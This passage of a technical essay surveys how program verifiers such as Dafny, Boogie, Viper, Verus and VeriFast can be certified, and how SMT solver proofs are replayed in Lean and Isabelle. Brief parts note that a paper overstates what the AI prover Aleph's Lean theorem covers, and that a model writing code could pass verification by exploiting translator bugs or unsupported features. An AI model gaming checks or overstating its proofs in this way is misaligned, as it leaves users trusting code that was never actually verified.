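Aleph proved two theorems about another Plonky3 function, which sets how far one round of a cryptographic test may reduce its data. The paper describes the second theorem as showing that the result never exceeds the distance to the final size, but the Lean statement it prints covers only calls in which no further input is waiting to join the computation. The kernel correctly accepted that theorem, and only a person who compares the statement with the description will notice the difference. Four more theorems about the function still had `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

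Klaus and colleagues acknowledge differences between Rust and Hax's translation of it, and say they kept to simple functions that Hax handles reliably. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) uses five programs to show that code can compile, pass its tests and translate to F* through Hax without warnings while hiding a security flaw.

Verus and kernel-checked verification of Rust code both require users to trust a translator and a specification, so the kernel only removes the need to trust the condition generator and the solver. That still helps if a model writes only the proofs, but a model that also writes the Rust code could exploit an error in the translator, which the kernel would not detect.

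### A billion calls a second

Engineers who use SMT-based verifiers also defend them on practical grounds. According to the Verus guide, the solver often proves simple facts about integers and booleans without help, though programmers have to put effort into more complex proofs and usually have to spell out induction. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys et al.) says that verifying a mainstream program inside a proof assistant is hard for engineers because they have to work with the program as a term in the assistant's logic instead of in its own syntax.

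The Amazon Web Services (AWS) authorization engine is the strongest example of what an SMT-based verifier can deliver. The engine decides whether a customer's policies allow a request, and services call it more than a billion times a second. Over four years, AWS replaced the old Java engine with one written in Dafny and compiled to Java. The new engine went into production in early 2024 without incident and answers about three times as fast as the old one.

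The new engine has a large trusted base even for a Dafny program. Besides Dafny's front end, Boogie and the solver, the team trusts 1,557 lines of axioms about Java's libraries. It also trusts its own compiler, which it wrote because the standard one produced slow Java that reviewers could hardly read. The team tested this compiler against Dafny's standard compilers on randomly generated programs and found several bugs. Engineers also reviewed the generated Java, and a separate tool checked it for problems such as null-pointer errors.

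About a third of the project's effort went into testing and validation. The team first wrote the specification as an executable model and compared it with the old engine on generated inputs, which uncovered 13 differences. It later proved 52 lemmas about the specification, for example that a policy denying a request overrides any policy allowing it. Throughout 2023 the new engine ran alongside the old one on real requests, which exposed seven more differences. All seven came from the specification, not the tools or proofs. In one case the team had dropped milliseconds from dates to simplify the proofs, but the old engine depended on them. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ production samples.

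Those samples are good evidence that no verifier bug was causing visible damage. If they were independent draws from the traffic, they would rule out a mismatch rate above about 3 in 10¹⁵ with 95 percent confidence. At a billion calls a second, that rate would still allow about one mismatch every four days. The samples also may not include the unusual inputs an attacker would choose. The proofs do cover rare inputs, but they only show that the code meets its specification. Most new programs also have no predecessor that can supply the right answers, so a team that uses Dafny for one of them can't expect the same assurance.

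Most changes to the code or its environment broke at least one of the automated proofs, which delayed deployments by up to 14 days until the team rewrote the most fragile ones.

The project also tests the claim that people can catch errors in a specification by reading it. The specification for matching wildcards such as `photo-*.jpg` is easy to read at about ten lines, while the fast implementation takes 220, half of them annotations for the prover. Yet corner cases of wildcard matching were among the mismatches that turned up in production traffic. Reading the specification was not enough, but the team could also run it and compare its answers with the old engine's. A bare "unsat" can't be cross-checked in a comparable way, whereas a Lean user can check a proof with one of the independent kernels that the Lean project now hosts on a public site.

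### Amazon's move to Lean for Cedar

Another Amazon team moved from an SMT-based verifier to Lean. The team develops Cedar, an open-source language for authorization policies, and first modelled it in Dafny. The Cedar project's proposal to move to Lean put the model at about 6,000 lines and argued for switching while it was still small. AWS lists Lean's small trusted computing base as one of three reasons for choosing it, along with its fast runtime and extensive libraries.

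Lean checks proofs about Cedar's model, while the production code is separate, handwritten Rust. The team connects the two by running both on millions of random inputs and comparing the outputs. *A Lean Formalization of Cedar* (Shah, 2024) reports that while the model was still in Dafny, this testing found 25 bugs and failed proof attempts found 4. Chakarov and colleagues argue that their engine offers higher assurance that the running code matches its specification, because they compile the verified program itself. Their argument depends on their compiler being correct, but it shows why comparing trusted bases by size can mislead. Cedar's proofs rest on a smaller checker, but only testing links the model they cover to the code that customers run.

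Cedar also still uses solvers to answer users' queries, such as whether one set of policies allows everything that another allows. De Moura notes in his slides that the Cedar team has proved the method behind these queries sound and complete in Lean, but that the answers depend on a trusted SMT encoder and solver.

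## The case for certifying the verifier's translation

A team with thousands of lines of working Dafny can trust less software without porting the code to Lean. It can keep the verifier and have a proof assistant check that the verifier translated the program correctly. The front end and the condition generator would then leave the trusted base, and the programmers would still write annotations and let a solver do the proving.

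Without certification, a lot of code has to be trusted. Parthasarathy, Müller and Summers (2021) report in *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator* that Boogie has over 30,000 lines of C#. The part of Dafny that translates programs into Boogie has another 17,200 lines, according to Parthasarathy, Dardinier and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Trustworthy Automated Program Verifiers*.

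The theorem that would make this code harmless is short:

```
if    the verification condition generated for program P is valid
then  no execution of P that starts in a state satisfying its precondition fails
```

An execution fails when it reaches an `assert` whose condition is false. Boogie turns each postcondition into an `assert` at the end of the body, so violating the specification counts as a failure too. An execution that reaches a false `assume` stops without failing. A translator can therefore make a faulty program look correct by adding an extra `assume`, because the executions that would have failed stop before reaching the `assert`.

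Correctness for a verifier's translation differs from compiler correctness. A compiled program may do only what the source program could have done. A verifier's translation deliberately adds executions, and it needs to preserve only the source program's failing ones. If an added execution fails, the verifier may reject a correct program, which makes it less complete but not unsound.

Researchers have proved versions of this theorem separately for each run of a verifier, in a single proof that covers every run of a new generator, and as part of building a verifier inside a proof assistant.

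### A certificate for each run of Boogie

Parthasarathy, Müller and Summers did not think it practical to prove Boogie itself correct. Boogie is written in a language that has no full formal definition, and its repository had more than 5,000 commits, so a proof would have needed constant updates. They instead used translation validation, which proves for each run of a translator that the output is faithful to the input. Their modified Boogie writes an Isabelle proof for every procedure it verifies. Isabelle checks the proof without help from the user, so, as with tactics, nobody has to trust the code that wrote it.

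Certifying the verifier's translation first required defining in Isabelle what a Boogie program means, which nobody had done for a large part of the language. Users have to trust that definition.

Boogie works in phases. It cuts loops, then replaces assignments with assumptions, then builds the condition. For each phase the certificate proves that if the output is correct, so is the input, and chaining the three results gives the theorem. The paper illustrates the first phase with this program:

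```
assume i != 0;  j := 0
while (i != 0)  invariant Inv
{
  if (i < 5) { j := j + 1 }
  i := i - 1
}
assert j > 0

Inv  =  j >= 0 ∧ (i = 0 ⇒ j > 0)
```

Boogie turns it into a program without a loop, roughly as follows. The command `havoc` gives a variable an arbitrary value.

```
assume i != 0;  j := 0
assert Inv                     -- the invariant holds on entry
havoc i, j
assume Inv                     -- any state that satisfies the invariant
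either:
    assume i != 0
    if (i < 5) { j := j + 1 }
    i := i - 1
    assert Inv                 -- one pass preserves the invariant
    assume false               -- nothing more to check on this path
or:
    assume i = 0
    assert j > 0
```

One pass from an arbitrary state represents every pass of the real loop, provided Boogie lists every variable the loop may change. If it omitted `j`, then `j` would still be 0 after the `havoc`, and the invariant would rule out i = 0. No execution would reach the code after the loop, so Boogie could accept `assert j > 1000` there.

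The certificate rules this out by induction on the number of steps left in an execution. Some executions of the loop never end, but any that fails does so after finitely many steps. When the original program jumps back to the start of the loop, the proof uses the induction hypothesis. This works only if Boogie correctly identified the start of the loop and listed every variable the loop changes. An error in either makes the Isabelle proof fail, even though Parthasarathy and colleagues never had to formalize the graph theory that Boogie uses to find loops.

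### The absolute-value method without assignments

`Abs` has no loop, so the first phase leaves it alone. Its body consists of two branches, A and B, that join at C:

```
A:  assume x < 0;     y := -x;   go to C
B:  assume ¬(x < 0);  y := x;    go to C
C:  assert y >= 0
```

A solver's formula has no assignments, because a variable in it has one value throughout. The second phase therefore gives each new value of `y` its own name and states the value as an assumption. In Boogie's style the result is:

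```
A:  assume x < 0;     assume y1 = -x;  assume y3 = y1;   go to C
B:  assume ¬(x < 0);  assume y2 = x;   assume y3 = y2;   go to C
C:  assert y3 >= 0
```

The names `y1`, `y2` and `y3` start with arbitrary values, so the new program has far more executions than the old one. The assumptions then stop most of them. When x is −5, the original program sets `y` to 5. The certificate matches the original starting state with the set of all new states in which x is −5, whatever values the three names have. The first assumption about `y1` keeps only the states where `y1` is 5, and the next keeps only those where `y3` is also 5. Some states remain, and in all of them `y3` equals the original `y`, so if the original program failed at C, the new one would fail there too.

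The proof needs a set of states because picking the one right state at the start would require knowing every later assignment. It also has to show that the set never becomes empty, which requires each assumption to constrain a name that no earlier assumption on the path has constrained. Suppose the method went on to add 1 to `y` and Boogie reused the name `y3`. The translation would contain `assume y3 = y3 + 1`, which is false for every integer. Every execution would stop there, so any postcondition after it would verify, but the certificate for that run would fail to check.

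Tracking those names as sets was slow in Isabelle. Parthasarathy and colleagues instead number the names along the program's control flow, so the proof only has to compare the highest number used so far with the lowest still to come.

The last phase computes a weakest precondition for each block:

```
wp(C)  =  y3 ≥ 0
wp(A)  =  x < 0     ⇒  y1 = -x  ⇒  y3 = y1  ⇒  wp(C)
wp(B)  =  ¬(x < 0)  ⇒  y2 = x   ⇒  y3 = y2  ⇒  wp(C)

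condition:  for all x, y1, y2, y3,  wp(A) ∧ wp(B)
```

Eliminating the extra names turns this into the formula that the textbook rules gave for `Abs`. Boogie's actual condition is longer because it also includes axioms that describe Boogie's type system. It has the form "if the axioms hold, then the weakest precondition holds", so contradictory axioms would make it true for every program. The certificate therefore constructs a concrete interpretation of types and functions, proves that the type axioms hold in it, and only then concludes that the weakest precondition holds.

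Axioms that the program declares get no such check. A procedure counts as correct if it never fails whenever the declared axioms are true, so if a front end emitted contradictory axioms, every procedure would count as correct.

### Which Boogie programs have certificates

The evaluation used 100 programs from Boogie's own test suite. All of them verified and used only supported features, though some needed small manual changes first. The tool produced certificates for 96. Two of the four failures looked easy to fix, and the other two came from function calls that mix two representations of integers or booleans.

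Ten further programs implemented small algorithms, such as partitioning an array, in 22 to 76 lines. Their certificates were 1,534 to 4,753 lines long, and Isabelle took 19 to 53 seconds per program to check them. That is slow compared with a typical verifier run, but Parthasarathy and colleagues point out that a team needs certificates only for the versions it releases.

A bigger limitation is that the tool does not support bit-vectors or Boogie's maps, and Dafny's translation uses maps to represent memory. The certificates also begin at the loop-cutting phase, so users still have to trust Boogie's earlier steps, which turn the program into a graph, remove unused variables and replace procedure calls with their specifications.

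### From Viper to Boogie

A front end's translation changes the program more than Boogie's does, because the source language often has concepts that Boogie lacks. Viper is an intermediate language for programs that use shared memory, and verifiers for Go, Python, Rust and Java translate into it. A Viper program needs some permission to read a memory location and full permission to write to it. Boogie has neither memory nor permissions, so Viper's translator represents them as two maps, one for the values and one for the permissions. In one example from the 2024 paper, three Viper statements become 18 lines of Boogie.

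Parthasarathy and colleagues extended the existing translator so that each run produces an Isabelle proof that the Viper program is correct if the Boogie program is correct. The proof uses a simulation argument to show that for every failing Viper execution, some Boogie execution also fails. They split each Viper statement into small effects, such as checking a permission and then removing it, and proved general lemmas for combining the results. They changed fewer than 500 lines of the translator, which now emits hints, such as which of several possible translations it chose.

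Some checks are far from the code that relies on them. Viper's translator generates a single check in the Boogie program that a method's precondition is well-defined, for example that it avoids division by zero, and doesn't repeat the check where other methods call that method. Omitting it there is sound only because the check exists elsewhere, so the certificate has to use that fact to justify the translation of every call.

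The Viper certificates also justify axioms that the Boogie certificates assume. Viper's translator declares axioms about memory and permissions, and the proof constructs an interpretation in which they hold. This requires a model of Boogie's maps, which are awkward to model because a map can be one of its own keys. Parthasarathy and colleagues replaced the maps with ordinary functions and modelled only the kinds of map that Viper uses. They think the same approach would work for Dafny's translation.

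| | Boogie, algorithm examples | Viper |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 10 | 72 files with 299 methods |
| Program length | 22 to 76 lines | 54 lines on average |
| Certificate length | 1,534 to 4,753 lines | 2,217 lines on average |
| Checking time | 19 to 53 seconds | 39 seconds on average, about 4 minutes at most |
| Main gaps | Maps, bit-vectors, the steps before loops are cut | Loops, recursive predicates, functions that read memory |

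Isabelle accepted the proofs for all 72 files. But the files came from test suites, and the researchers chose those that fitted the supported subset or that they could rewrite to fit, so the result is little evidence of what share of real Viper programs the method can handle. They also switched off some of the translator's simplifications. They expect adding loops to be straightforward, because Viper can replace a loop with its invariant much as it replaces a call with a specification.

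In principle, the two sets of certificates can be combined into one proof from Viper to the solver's formula. But the Viper proof ends at Boogie's syntax tree and the 2021 Boogie proof starts from the control-flow graph, so combining them also requires a proof of the step from the syntax tree to the graph.

### A Dafny generator proved correct once

A generator proved correct needs no certificate for each run, provided the proof is about the program that people run. *Featherweight VeriFast* (Vogels, Jacobs and Piessens, 2015) gives a machine-checked proof that the core method behind VeriFast, a verifier for C and Java, is sound. That proof would not reveal a bug in VeriFast's own code.

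Nezamabadi and colleagues avoided this gap by writing a new generator as a function inside HOL4, a proof assistant related to HOL Light. They first defined what Dafny programs do by writing an interpreter. They then stated weakest-precondition rules and proved them sound against that interpreter. Finally, they proved that the generator produces only conditions that the rules allow. Because the work is split this way, a faster generator would need a new proof only for the last step.

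The soundness theorem for Dafny guarantees that each method terminates and meets its specification. Boogie's theorem is weaker on termination, since a Boogie procedure that loops forever is correct as long as no `assert` fails. Proving the Dafny theorem for methods that call one another required induction over the order of calls and over the quantities that programmers declare to be decreasing.

The subset has integers, booleans, strings, one-dimensional arrays, `while` loops and mutually recursive methods. It lacks classes, algebraic data types and functions as values, which ordinary Dafny programs use heavily. No solver is connected yet. The researchers proved the conditions by hand for only two methods: one that swaps two array elements, and McCarthy's 91 function, a standard verifier test, which returns 91 for every input n up to 100 and n − 10 for larger inputs. They did not attempt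 the conditions for their linear search or summation examples, because manual proof "does not scale well".

The same project has a verified compiler from this subset to CakeML, a language whose compiler to machine code is also verified. The certificates for Boogie and Viper do not come with a comparable compiler. For the 91 function, the final theorem is about the generated CakeML function and states the expected result directly. Dafny's parser supplied the program, so anyone who reads only the Dafny source has to trust that the parser passed on the same program. Reading the theorem removes the need for that trust.

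The interpreter is part of what users trust, and it differs from Dafny in at least one place. According to Dafny's reference, a new array holds arbitrary values, but the interpreter fills it with a default value, and the generated conditions assume this. A method that relies on a new array being full of zeros could therefore pass verification. This is harmless with the project's own compiler, which follows the same interpreter, but the method could behave incorrectly when compiled with one of Dafny's standard compilers.

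### Verifiers built inside a proof assistant

Velvet is a verifier for imperative programs that exists only as a library in Lean. A Velvet program looks much like a Dafny program, with preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. *WybeCoder* (2026) has language models write verified code in Velvet, and its prompt explains that keywords such as `method` and `while` are macros that expand into ordinary Lean. Lean can run the program directly, without a separate front end to translate it.

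Velvet gets its verification conditions from Loom, a framework for building verifiers. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) explains that Loom is formalized in Lean, so Lean's kernel has checked the theorem that valid conditions imply a correct program. In the paper's example, a method that decides whether a number is not prime, SMT-based automation and Lean's tactics proved 14 conditions. If the automation misses a condition, a user can prove it by hand in Lean or give it to an AI prover such as Aristotle. Dafny users in the same position usually have to add hints and hope that Z3 succeeds on the next try.

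Velvet verifies only programs written in Velvet, so a team with existing Rust code needs either a translator into Lean or a verifier that handles Rust. *Corten* (2026) takes the second approach, in Rocq. Following the Rust Reference, it defines the semantics of a typed form of Rust that is close to the source, and it proves its reasoning rules sound one language construct at a time. On synthetic tests, its automation makes proofs two to four times shorter than proofs done directly from the semantics. Its main case study covers the memory safety of two functions in a memory allocator, whereas people use Verus at a much larger scale.

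In *Foundational VeriFast*, Jacobs (2026) objects that working directly inside Rocq constrains the user experience and rules out fast SMT solvers. (Velvet shows that a verifier inside a proof assistant can at least call one.) He wants people to keep using VeriFast, which has about 30,000 lines of OCaml, and to have Rocq repeat its work afterwards.

VeriFast runs each function on symbols instead of concrete values and keeps a list of the memory locations that the function owns. When the function reads through a pointer, VeriFast looks for a matching entry, using an SMT solver to check whether the two addresses must be equal. For Rust programs, it can now record which entry matched and which branches turned out to be impossible, and write these hints into a Rocq script. A second version of the algorithm, written and proved sound in Rocq, follows the hints. Rocq then proves the equalities and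 contradictions itself with a few simple tactics, so neither VeriFast nor its solver needs to be trusted.

This is the only project described here that removes both the translation and the solver from the trusted base while keeping the original tool. It is also the least mature. Jacobs describes it as an early result, demonstrated on one program that reverses a linked list. The Rocq version can't handle loops, structs or generics. Nobody has validated the definition of Rust behind it, which is known to wrongly treat every local variable as alive until the function ends. It could therefore accept a program that uses a variable's memory after the variable's lifetime has ended.

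### Coverage, upkeep and cost

| | Certificate for each run (Boogie, Viper) | Generator proved once (Dafny in HOL4) | Verifier inside a prover (Velvet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Parts of existing languages | A small part of Dafny | All of Velvet, but no existing Dafny or Rust code |
| When the tool or language changes | Certificates for affected programs may fail until someone updates the proof generation | Someone has to extend the proof before release | New features need rules with proofs |
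| Extra cost per run | Usually under a minute for short programs | No certificate to check | No certificate to check |
| Meaning of the language | Trusted | Trusted | Given by Lean |

Certificates for each run make the translator easier to maintain. The developers of Boogie can rewrite a phase for speed at any time, and at worst some programs go without certificates for a while. Users notice, because a certificate that no longer matches the translator fails to check. A verified generator always matches its proof, but every improvement has to wait for a new proof, which could be a serious burden for a language that changes as often as Dafny.

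Checking each run also suits proofs from a language model. The model can try hundreds of versions against the fast verifier, and only the version that somebody wants to use needs a certificate. If that version passed because of a translation bug, certification fails, even if nobody knew about the bug. This protection works only if users refuse programs without certificates, because a model could otherwise bypass it, even by accident, by using a feature that certification doesn't support.

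That policy isn't available for Dafny yet. Nezamabadi and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that they knew of no earlier condition generator for Dafny built on verified foundations, and theirs handles only small programs. The AWS authorization engine, for example, could not use any of the tools above without much more research. I think certificates for each run are still the most promising choice for such code, mainly because they don't require replacing a working verifier.

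### What stays trusted, and the position of Verus

The theorem at the start of this section assumes that the verification condition is valid, and for Boogie and Viper the evidence for that is still Z3's "unsat" result. *Certifying C program correctness with respect to CompCert with VeriFast* (2021), which describes an earlier certificate-producing version of VeriFast, notes that Boogie's certificates "do not currently prove the VC itself". A soundness bug in Z3 could therefore cause a false acceptance even if the certificate for the translation is perfect. Users also have to trust that the formula in the Isabelle certificate matches the one Boogie sent to Z3, since these are separate outputs.

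If a verifier inside Lean calls a solver and admits the answer as an axiom, the solver is still part of the trusted base. To remove it, Lean has to check evidence for the answer, for example by replaying the solver's proof in its kernel.

Verus has some foundational work but seems to have no published certificates for its runs and no verified generator. *VerusBelt* (Hance, Elbeheiry et al., 2026) gives a semantic foundation for the special types that Verus adds to Rust to help with proofs. That supports the design of the type system but doesn't certify the code that translates a particular Rust function into a Z3 query, so users still have to trust that code as well as the solver.

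## The case for replaying solver proofs inside a kernel

Even with the certificates for Boogie and Viper, the evidence that a verification condition is valid is an "unsat" from Z3 without a proof. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for verified code generation, counts this against Dafny because Z3 is a very large program with "a known history of bugs".

When a solver concludes that a formula has no solution ("unsat"), it derives a contradiction, and it can log the steps as a proof certificate. Proof replay turns that log into a theorem. A translator matches each step to a lemma or a tactic in a proof assistant, and the kernel checks the resulting proof. Because of this check, nobody has to trust the solver or the translator, just as nobody has to trust a tactic. If a bug leads the solver to a wrong "unsat", it either can't complete the log or writes a step that fails the check. *Generating and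 Exploiting Automated Reasoning Proof Certificates*, an article on how the solver cvc5 produces proofs, puts automated reasoning tools at a few hundred thousand lines of code and proof checkers at a few thousand.

### The absolute-value method as a certificate

For the method `Abs`, the verifier asks the solver whether any x satisfies (x < 0 ∧ −x < 0) ∨ (¬(x < 0) ∧ x < 0). With a for "x < 0" and b for "−x < 0", a log of the refutation could look like this:

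```
1.  (a ∧ b) ∨ (¬a ∧ a)     the formula sent to the solver
2.  ¬a ∨ ¬b                linear arithmetic, coefficients 1 and 1
3.  ¬(a ∧ b)               from 2
4.  ¬(¬a ∧ a)              propositional logic
5.  false                  from 1, 3 and 4
```

Only line 2 depends on arithmetic. Its coefficients tell the checker what to multiply each inequality by before adding them:

```
1 · ( x < 0)
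1 · (-x < 0)
------------
      0 < 0
```

The sum is false, so a and b can't both hold. Besides the inequalities, this step needs only the two coefficients as evidence. With coefficients 1 and 2, the sum would be −x < 0, which is not a contradiction, so the check would fail.

Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable coefficients exist whenever a finite set of linear inequalities has no solution in the real numbers. For x ≥ 1, y ≥ 2x and y ≤ 1, they are 2, 1 and 1:

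```
2 · (1 - x  ≤ 0)
1 · (2x - y ≤ 0)
1 · (y - 1  ≤ 0)
----------------
      1 ≤ 0
```

The solver may have to search for the coefficients, while the checker only multiplies and adds. Integer problems can require more than coefficients. The equation 2x = 1 has no integer solution, but no coefficients can refute it because x = ½ satisfies it. The solver then has to use a rounding or divisibility argument, and the certificate has to record that argument too.

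*Lean-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) describes how such steps become Lean proofs. Its tactic sends a Lean goal to cvc5 and rebuilds the returned proof in Lean. For cvc5's rule that adds inequalities, the tactic uses one of nine theorems of the form "if a < b and c < d, then a + c < b + d", one for each combination of <, ≤ and =. Each theorem holds in any ordered ring, so it covers both integers and reals. Another procedure, which the researchers proved correct in Lean, can simplify x + (−x) to 0.

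Lean-SMT handles 163 of cvc5's proof rules with theorems, 37 with tactics and 5 with procedures proved correct. Together these make up about 30 percent of the more than 662 rules in cvc5's format. If Lean-SMT can't rebuild a step, it leaves that step for the user to prove, so a missing rule makes it less complete but not unsound.

Replay also guards against errors in translating the goal for the solver. The solver's language assumes that every type has at least one element, but Lean allows empty types. The solver may therefore conclude from "every element of T has property P" that some element has it, which is false if T is empty. When a proof step depends on this assumption, Lean-SMT rebuilds it only if Lean can establish that T has an element.

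### Kernels, proved checkers and ordinary programs

Isabelle's `smt` method and Lean-SMT pass every step through a kernel. SMTCoq, a tool for Rocq, instead runs a program that reads the whole certificate and accepts or rejects it. Its developers proved in Rocq that the program accepts a certificate only if the formula holds. Using a procedure that has been proved correct in this way is called computational reflection. It can be fast, but any change to the certificate format requires a new correctness proof. Mohamed and colleagues chose replay partly because cvc5's format was still changing and because Lean is slower than Rocq at running programs inside its logic. The SMTCoq version they tested accepts proofs only from versions of the solver veriT up to 2016.

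Carcara, written in Rust, and Ethos, written in C++, are standalone checkers. Nobody has proved Carcara correct, so it belongs to the trusted base, as Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues point out in *Improving the SMT Proof Reconstruction Pipeline in Isabelle/HOL* (2025). Ethos also relies on a file that describes cvc5's proof rules. If that file contained an unsound rule, Ethos would accept proofs that use it. In Lean or Isabelle, somebody has to prove a lemma for each rule or write a tactic that derives each use of it, so an unsound step would have no proof.

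| Where the check happens | Examples | Trusted, besides the formula | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay in a kernel | Isabelle's `smt`, Lean-SMT | The kernel | Slow on large proofs |
| A checker proved correct and then run | SMTCoq | The kernel, plus the compiler and any code extraction if the checker runs as compiled code | A new format needs a new correctness proof |
| A standalone checker | Carcara, Ethos | The whole checker and the proof rules | Nobody has proved the checker correct |

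*PBLean* (2026), a Lean checker for a different kind of solver proof, offers both kernel-checked proof terms and a proved checker that runs as compiled code.

Standalone checkers are still useful to people who want evidence without learning a proof assistant. According to *Generating and Exploiting Automated Reasoning Proof Certificates*, AWS used automated reasoning in a 2021 audit of its compliance with a payment-card security standard. The outside auditor expanded the evidence it accepts to include the output of solvers that produce auditable proofs. As in proof-carrying code, the auditor can check the claim without trusting the company or its solver.

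### cvc5 proofs in Isabelle

Sascha Böhme and Tjark Weber pioneered this kind of replay in 2010 with proofs from Z3. They found these proofs hard to rebuild because a single logged step could cover a lot of reasoning. Isabelle later gained support for veriT, whose more detailed proof format developed into a shared one called Alethe. Each Alethe step names a rule, its premises and its conclusion. The specification defines 103 rules. The arithmetic step for `Abs` would use the rule `la_generic`, which takes the coefficients as arguments.

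Lachnitt and her co-authors extended cvc5 to write Alethe proofs and adapted Isabelle to replay them. They tested the result on 5,000 goals from 50 randomly chosen libraries in Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs. Each goal had several versions, with between 16 and 1,024 possibly relevant facts attached. The solvers had five minutes per problem, and Isabelle had 20 minutes to rebuild each proof.

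| Facts per goal | cvc5 proofs | Replayed | Average time | veriT proofs | Replayed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,327 | 1,326 | 0.39 s | 1,305 | 1,295 | 0.13 s |
| 128 | 2,524 | 2,508 | 0.52 s | 2,331 | 2,307 | 0.21 s |
| 1,024 | 2,924 | 2,906 | 1.30 s | 2,607 | 2,560 | 0.33 s |

The times are for replay alone, on problems that both solvers solved. Isabelle rebuilt more than 99 percent of cvc5's proofs in every set. The failures were often timeouts on `la_generic` or on holes, which are steps that state a conclusion without enough detail to check it efficiently. Replay took longer for cvc5 than for veriT because cvc5's proofs are longer and Isabelle's code was tuned to veriT. With 1,024 facts, cvc5's proofs averaged 270 lines in Alethe, compared with 110 in its own format and 195 for veriT's proofs.

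Replay did less well under the short time limits of everyday use. Sledgehammer, the Isabelle tool that sends goals to outside provers, called the `smt` method 267 times on Isabelle's main library, with a limit of 10 seconds per call. Replay succeeded on 257 of these goals with veriT, 243 with cvc5 and 119 with Z3. Still, cvc5 handled four of the eight goals that both veriT and Z3 failed on.

A kernel can greatly limit the harm from flawed replay code. At the start of the project, Isabelle's replay code supported only part of Alethe, and even its active developers weren't sure which part. It also accepted some proofs that didn't follow the Alethe standard. This would be alarming in a standalone checker, but Isabelle's kernel still had to accept every step, so the main consequences were failed replays and long debugging sessions.

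### Lean-SMT and proofs with holes

Mohamed and colleagues tested Lean-SMT on 5,000 problems that Sledgehammer had generated. The solver cvc5 produced 2,868 proofs, and Lean-SMT checked 2,866 of them, including 2,847 without holes. Replay took less than a second for 98 percent of the problems and less than five seconds for the rest.

A harder test used 24,817 problems from the 2024 international SMT competition, with 20 minutes for solving and checking together:

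| Solver and checker | Proofs produced | Checked | Checked with no holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| cvc5 and Lean-SMT | 21,595 | 15,271 | 14,099 |
| cvc5 and Ethos | 21,541 | 21,196 | 18,018 |
| veriT and SMTCoq | 4,178 | 4,178 | 4,178 |

The paper's headline figure of 71 percent for Lean-SMT includes proofs with holes, in which Lean-SMT checked every step except the missing ones. The last column excludes results that require trusting the solver, and it gives 65 percent for Lean-SMT and 84 percent for Ethos. Lean-SMT's checking time was usually within a factor of ten of Ethos's. Mohamed and his co-authors attribute part of the gap to the lack of fast built-in arrays in Lean's kernel.

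Neither set of problems came mainly from program verifiers, and both used only theories that the replay tools supported, chiefly linear arithmetic and uninterpreted functions. The success rates therefore can't predict how much of a Dafny project's output Lean or Isabelle could replay.

### Where replay breaks down

Solvers simplify a formula before they start searching, and these simplifications are hard to log. The solver cvc5 has 34 such preprocessing passes. One of them looks for an equation x = t and replaces x with t everywhere else. A detailed proof has to justify what this does to every formula that mentions x, and earlier attempts to produce proofs for the pass had failed. Now cvc5 logs the whole substitution as one large step and expands it only after finding a contradiction. This delay also avoids writing detailed proofs for the many dead ends in a search.

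Expansion isn't always possible. Alethe's `lia_generic` rule lets a proof assert any valid disjunction of linear integer inequalities without explaining why it holds. The checker then has to find the argument itself, which could in principle take more than polynomial time. Carcara can fill in most such steps from veriT by getting detailed proofs from cvc5.

Even a well-documented step may not fit the target format. Alethe had no efficient way to express some of cvc5's arithmetic rules, such as multiplying both sides of an inequality by a positive number, so Lachnitt and colleagues added new rules to the standard.

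Quantifiers may cause less trouble than one would expect. Finding the right instance of a "for all" fact is hard for a solver, but the certificate can then include that instance, and the kernel only has to substitute it. In the competition problems, Lean-SMT fully checked 53 percent of the proofs for problems without quantifiers and 75 percent of those for problems with them. The two groups may differ in size and difficulty, so these rates don't show that quantifiers help, but quantifiers were not the main obstacle in these problems.

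"There exists" facts are difficult to replay because a solver typically introduces a name for the thing that exists, and the proof assistant needs a definition of that name. Clune, Barbosa and Avigad (2026), in *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction*, avoid the problem by introducing these names in Lean before calling cvc5. Their method can still fail when Lean can't establish that a type has any elements.

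Some theories have no usable proof support. When Lachnitt and colleagues did their work, Alethe did not cover bit-vectors, which many verification tasks need to model machine words. Adding a theory can take a lot of work, since cvc5 has 72 kinds of inference and 183 rewrite rules for strings alone.

Isabelle can generate lemmas for many rewrite rules automatically, which should make new rules easier to support. Lachnitt and her co-authors conclude that such lemmas are faster and more robust than a general-purpose tactic, but the general tactic has the better reported figures in six of their seven benchmark sets. Both methods rebuilt at least 95 percent of the sampled steps.

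Isabelle's support for Z3 relies on an old proof format with large steps, little documentation and known bugs that Z3's developers did not plan to fix soon. In September 2022 Z3 gained a new format based on reverse unit propagation (RUP). To check that a clause follows from earlier ones, the checker assumes that every literal in the clause is false and follows the forced consequences until it reaches a contradiction. For example, if the earlier clauses are a and ¬a ∨ ¬b and the new clause is ¬b, the checker assumes b. The earlier clauses force ¬b, which contradicts that assumption, so the new clause follows.

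*Verifying Z3 RUP Proofs with the Interactive Theorem Provers Coq/Rocq and Agda* describes a Rocq checker for this format that Bryant, Lawrence and colleagues are developing for railway signalling. They have proved the checker's results correct for propositional logic and left the rules for integers and other data to future work. For `Abs`, that proof would cover the steps that combine the cases but not the step that adds the two inequalities.

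### Replay on verification conditions

*crush* (He, Zhang and Gupta, 2026) reports the closest test to a program verifier's workload, running a new Lean tactic on 754 verification conditions. Velvet supplied 504 of them, and most of the others came from two more verifiers built inside Lean. The tactic proved 709 conditions with cvc5's verdict taken on trust, and 693 when Lean's kernel had to accept a proof. Requiring that proof therefore lost only 16 conditions, or about 2 percent.

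Replay was only partly responsible for the success, because it proved just 241 conditions on its own. In 431 of the 432 replay failures that He and colleagues examined, cvc5 had found a contradiction but couldn't write an Alethe certificate for it. One reason was that cvc5 had no Alethe proofs for the theory of arrays, which Velvet's conditions use.

The tactic made up for this by using the solver's unsat core, a list of assumptions that are enough for a contradiction. It gave those assumptions to Lean's own tactics, such as `grind` and `omega`, which searched for a new proof. The solver then mainly selects the relevant assumptions, and the kernel checks the proof that Lean's tactics find instead of the solver's.

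Clune and colleagues take an intermediate approach. Their tactic collects useful facts that cvc5 derived while solving the problem, uses `grind` to prove each one, and writes the result into the user's file as an ordinary Lean proof. Later runs don't need the solver, which matters because, as they note, renaming a variable or changing the solver version can break an automated proof.

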